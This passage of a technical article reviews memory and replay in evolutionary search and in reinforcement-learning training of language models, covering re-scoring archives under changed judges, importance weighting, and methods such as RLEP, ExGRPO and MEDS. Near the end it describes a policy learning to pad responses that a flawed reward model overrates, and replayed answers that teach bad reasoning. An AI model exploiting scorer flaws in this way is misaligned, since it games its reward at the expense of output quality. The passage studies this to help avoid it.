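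Memory helps mainly when earlier conditions return. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues cite experiments by Yang in which memory significantly improved two algorithms on objectives that changed in a cycle. Branke found that memory did not help when earlier conditions never returned. Memory can also fail if the optimum returns to a slightly different place, and it may not help much without another source of diversity. Most of the standard benchmarks in the survey have recurring changes, so their results probably overstate how well memory would work on problems that keep changing in new ways. *Clustering-based Transfer Learning for Dynamic Multimodal MultiObjective Evolutionary Algorithm* (2025) also warns that old solutions can mislead a search after drastic or unfamiliar changes.

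Yuan and Yang (2013), in *On the performance of a hybrid genetic algorithm in dynamic environments*, compared three algorithms that had a memory with a hybrid that had none. The hybrid ran a conventional local search from every member of its population. The best point of the test function moved every 5,000 evaluations. The table gives the average error with ten variables:

| Algorithm | Straight-line movement | Circular movement | Random movement |
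|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with memory | 61.2 | 107.4 | 86.2 |
| Newcomers, with memory | 65.7 | 97.0 | 94.6 |
| Hypermutation, with memory | 87.2 | 103.6 | 99.4 |
| Hybrid without memory | 4.5 | 2.0 | 5.9 |

Even when the optimum moved in a circle, memory had little chance to help, because a full circle took 25 changes and the errors after 50,000 evaluations cover only about ten. In another test, the optimum moved every 1,000 evaluations and so completed two circles, but the three algorithms with memory still had three to four times the hybrid's error. However, Yuan and Yang didn't test those algorithms without memory, and the local search could account for the hybrid's whole lead. The comparison shows that memory can't make up for a weak search, but it gives little evidence about whether memory helped or hurt.

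### Scores that no longer apply

Suppose a stored response scored 0.80 under the old judge, and the new judge scores responses 0.15 lower. A new response scores 0.72 under the new judge. A program that compares these scores directly would wrongly pick the stored response, which the new judge would score at only 0.65.

The same mistake can reverse a GRPO update. Suppose the group also contains two more new responses, which score 0.70 and 0.66:

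| Response | Advantage with the old score | Advantage after re-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | +1.57 | −1.14 |
| New, 0.72 | 0 | +1.31 |
| New, 0.70 | −0.39 | +0.61 |
| New, 0.66 | −1.18 | −0.79 |

With the old score, training reinforces the stored response most strongly. After re-scoring, it discourages that response most strongly.

A more lenient judge causes the opposite problem. If the new judge adds 0.15, a stored response with a recorded score of 0.80 would now score 0.95, but a new response that scores 0.85 would replace it. This error is harder to undo because the program deletes the better response.

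Old scores can mislead even if the judge hasn't changed. Suppose 100 responses all have a true score of 0.70, and the judge's scores vary randomly around it with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 100 scores will be about 0.83 on average. A program that stores the top response with its score will record this inflated number, but scoring the response again would give 0.70 on average.

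A stored response needs a fresh score from the current scorer before it is compared with new responses. Adding a fixed correction to the old scores is rarely enough, since new versions of the scorer often rank responses in a different order.

Re-scoring a whole archive can take many judge calls. An archive with three responses for each of 7,500 prompts has 22,500 entries, and scoring them all again takes about as many calls as 44 training steps at 512 responses per step. The program can make fewer calls by re-scoring stored responses only when it is about to use them. If each group has 16 new responses and two stored ones, this adds 12.5% to the scoring. But the entries that the program doesn't draw keep their old scores, so it can't safely use those scores to decide what to delete.

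Researchers who train simulated robots from human preferences already re-score past behaviour when the reward model changes. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) keeps the robot's past actions in a buffer for reuse and recalculates every reward in the buffer each time the reward model is updated during training. Earlier work had mostly used algorithms that learn only from recent behaviour, because those cope better with a changing reward. Lee and colleagues report that reusing the relabelled experience greatly reduced the amount of behaviour and human feedback that training required. *PRIMT* (2025) follows the same procedure. Re-scoring everything is practical there because a small network calculates the rewards, whereas a language-model judge has to process every response again.

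### Keeping an archive comparable

Scores can stop being comparable even when nobody changes the scorer. In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a search for better agent scaffolds, which are programs that coordinate a language model's calls and tool use. A language model proposes new scaffolds based on an archive of earlier ones. To save money, the researchers tested the first ten scaffolds on all 300 tasks and later ones on only 60.

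The 60 selected tasks are those on which scaffolds differed most, so an average over them isn't comparable to an average over all 300. For example, a new scaffold that would solve 74% of all tasks might solve only 55% of the selected ones and lose its place to an older scaffold with a recorded score of 70%.

Luo and colleagues compared these raw averages with scores from a statistical model that predicts the results on the untested tasks. They replayed 24 complete search runs, in which they knew every scaffold's result on all 300 tasks. Archive regret is the difference in average score between the ten best scaffolds so far and the ten that the method ranked highest:

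| Score | Rank correlation with full results | Correct order for close pairs | Archive regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 0.865 | 69.8% | 0.0102 |
| Completed by the model | 0.862 | 73.2% | 0.0043 |

The rank correlations are almost the same, but the raw averages led to more than twice the archive regret.

The effect on the final result is less certain. In new searches without the statistical model, with three runs per benchmark, the average test score fell from 0.708 to 0.697, but scores rose on two of the four benchmarks.

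The model's estimates of each task's difficulty stay fixed during the search, so the program never has to re-score the archive. This works because the tasks and their grading stay the same. If a new judge graded the tasks, those estimates would also be out of date, and at least some old scaffolds would need retesting.

### Replaying answers from an earlier run

In language-model training, replay usually means adding stored correct answers to the policy's new ones. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *RLEP*, tested this on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model:

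1. They trained the model for 400 steps with a variant of GRPO.
2. The trained model wrote 64 answers to each question. A verifier checked them, and the program stored the correct ones for each question that had at least two.
3. They started again from the original model. For each question, the new policy wrote 16 answers and the program added two stored ones.
4. The program calculated advantages over all 18 answers and updated the policy.

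Replay matters most on questions that the policy can't yet solve. If all 16 new answers are wrong, the policy learns nothing from an ordinary group. Adding two correct replayed answers gives each of them an advantage of +2.83 and each wrong answer an advantage of −0.35. If 15 of the 16 new answers are already correct, adding two more correct ones hardly changes the update.

The second run matched the first run's best accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after 135 steps instead of 380. It also reached higher peaks:

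| Benchmark | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.2% | 39.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 19.8% | 22.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 77.0% | 82.2% |

The AIME gains are small. Each year's competition has only 30 problems, so a gain of 2.5 points is less than one problem. Zhang, Fu and colleagues give no results from repeated runs, which would show how much of the difference is due to chance. Replay added less than five seconds to a step of about 160 seconds, but the comparison of step counts leaves out the first run and the 64 answers per question. The method therefore saves time only for developers who already have a trained model or would have to restart anyway.

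The researchers also tried replaying wrong answers along with correct ones but saw no measurable improvement. They suggest that models make too many different mistakes for old ones to be informative.

### Answers that the current policy did not write

GRPO's update estimates an average over the policy's own responses. Stored answers are "off-policy" because they come from another model or an earlier version of the policy. If the policy would write a stored answer once in a thousand attempts but the training program puts it in every group, that answer influences the update far more than it would if every response were sampled from the policy.

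The standard correction is the importance weighting described earlier for preference labels. The program multiplies a stored answer's contribution by

w = π(y) / π_past(y)

where π is the current policy and π_past is the model that wrote the answer. Suppose that model wrote the answer 10% of the time and the current policy writes it 0.1% of the time. The weight is 0.01, so the answer has almost no effect. The correction makes the estimate right on average, but it also removes most of the extra influence that was the reason for replaying a rare answer.

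*RLEP* doesn't make this correction. Its formula uses the policy from just before the update in place of π_past, which treats stored answers as if that policy had just written them. *ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025) criticises this omission in *RLEP* and two other methods. Its own method calculates the weight w for each token and then replaces it with w/(w + c), where c is a constant. With c = 0.1, a weight of 0.01 becomes 0.09 and a weight of 100 becomes 0.999. This gives up some accuracy in the estimate so that rare answers keep more influence and no single answer can dominate the update.

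*ExGRPO* stores correct answers during the run. It favours questions that the policy solves about half the time, and stops replaying a question once every new answer to it is correct. For each question, it replays the stored answer that the current policy is least uncertain about, so it does little to bring back unusual answers. Across five models, it scored on average 3.5 points higher on mathematics and 7.6 points higher on other reasoning benchmarks than training without replay.

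### Restoring suppressed solutions

Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, use stored solutions to bring back kinds of reasoning that training has made rare. They first simulated a simple policy that could give two kinds of correct answer with equal rewards. In 92.4% of 900 runs, one kind became so rare that a group would contain less than one example on average. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered within the next 200 updates.

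Their method, targeted adaptive replay, begins by sampling 128 answers to each training problem from the base model. The program keeps the correct ones and selects up to three that differ most in meaning. During training, it compares how likely each stored answer is under the base model and under the current policy:

b = the average, over the answer's tokens, of log π_base − log π

gate = 1 − exp(−b), or zero if b is negative

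The gate measures how far the typical token's probability has fallen. If that probability has halved, the gate is 0.5. If the answer has become more likely, the gate is zero and the program skips the answer. Otherwise, the program trains the policy to imitate the answer, with a strength proportional to the gate, and concentrates on the tokens whose probability has fallen most. Because this imitation is separate from the GRPO update, it needs no importance weights. *DyJR* (2026) similarly keeps stored answers out of the reward-driven update and uses them only as a regulariser, an extra term that limits how the policy changes.

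The researchers trained two small Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table shows average pass@1 and pass@8 percentages across six benchmarks. All three replay methods used the same stored answers.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.9 / 44.2 | 36.7 / 59.9 |
| GRPO | 24.8 / 45.4 | 37.9 / 60.2 |
| Stored answers added to GRPO groups | 21.9 / 43.0 | 39.7 / 59.6 |
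| GRPO with constant imitation | 21.7 / 45.3 | 37.6 / 59.3 |
| Targeted adaptive replay | 24.9 / 46.9 | 41.2 / 61.1 |

Adding stored answers to the groups, much as *RLEP* does, hurt the smaller model. These answers came from the base model, not a trained one, so this isn't a direct test of *RLEP*. Constant imitation held both models back, which supports replaying an answer only when it is becoming rarer.

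The improvements over GRPO are modest. The smaller model's pass@1 barely changed, and about half of the larger model's 3.3-point gain comes from AMC 2023, where it solved four more of the 40 problems.

The evidence that the method preserves solutions is stronger. Li and colleagues count a correct solution as forgotten if its probability falls to a tenth or less of what it was under the base model. With targeted adaptive replay, the policy forgot at most 4% of solutions, far fewer than with ordinary GRPO. The benefit extended to solutions outside the store and to problems the policy had never seen. The method can't restore reasoning that never appeared in the base model's samples, and generating the 960,000 initial samples takes considerable compute for larger models.

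### Remembering mistakes

Stored history can also discourage repetition. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Past Is Not Past*, keep a record of the policy's wrong answers to each problem and lower the reward for making a similar mistake again. The method, called MEDS, identifies similar mistakes from the model's internal calculations as it begins to write the final answer. A clustering algorithm groups these records, and a response that falls into a group of n mistakes loses

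the smaller of α log(n + 1) and a fixed maximum

from its reward. With α = 0.1 and a maximum of 0.2, the penalty is 0.11 for a group of two and stops growing at seven. A wrong answer that belongs to no group thus ends up with a higher reward than a common one, which encourages the policy to try something else.

The researchers trained three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. Compared with DAPO, the GRPO variant they built on, average pass@1 rose from 63.1% to 66.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 55.6% to 56.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Pass@128 rose by 4.4 and 1.2 points, respectively.

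This need not conflict with *RLEP*, where replaying wrong answers didn't help. *RLEP* trained the policy on old mistakes that it might no longer make, whereas MEDS changes only the rewards of the policy's new responses and uses old mistakes to recognise which of those are repeats.

### How the scorer shapes the store

A correct solution to a mathematics problem stays correct however much the policy changes. The same problems also recur during training, with the same verifier. Memory helped evolutionary algorithms under these conditions, so the success of replay on such problems is unsurprising.

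Verified answers can still have faults that the verifier doesn't check for. Zhan and colleagues describe a "snowball effect" in which a model reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, the program stores it, and repeated replay teaches the bad reasoning. In one case, models began putting invalid blocks of code in their mathematics solutions, and the researchers traced this to stored answers. *ExGRPO* therefore prioritizes answers about which the policy is less uncertain, which had better reasoning on average.

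A store filled by a reward model is riskier, because choosing the highest-scoring responses also selects for the reward model's errors. In the padding example, the reward model scores padded responses above plain ones, although the plain ones are better. Suppose the policy pads 10% of its responses and the program stores the highest-scoring response from each group of eight. A padded response wins whenever the group contains one, so about 57% of the stored responses will be padded. Replaying them would teach the policy to pad more, even after developers had corrected the reward model, unless the program re-scored them with the corrected model.

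*RLEP*, *ExGRPO*, targeted adaptive replay and MEDS all keep the verifier fixed throughout training, so their results don't show whether memory helps a language model adapt to a changing reward. The reward model in *PEBBLE* does change, but only because it learns from more feedback, and the experiments use simulated robots.

Some of the designs would need changes to work with a scorer that might change. Targeted adaptive replay checks an answer only once, when it enters the store, so it would keep restoring the answer even if a new verifier would reject it. *Learning to Adjudicate* (2026), which trains a model to judge whether products match a shopper's search, avoids part of this problem by scoring new and replayed responses with the same procedure before each update. MEDS would be harder to adapt because its memory holds numerical summaries of mistakes, which a new verifier can't check.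 It would also need to store the responses themselves.

Developers who expect the reward to change also have a reason to store some responses that the current scorer rates poorly. If the program in the padding example had kept only the top response from each group, it would have discarded every plain response in the same group as a padded one, and developers would want to replay those plain responses after correcting the reward. A random sample of all responses, stored alongside the best ones, would be 90% plain.
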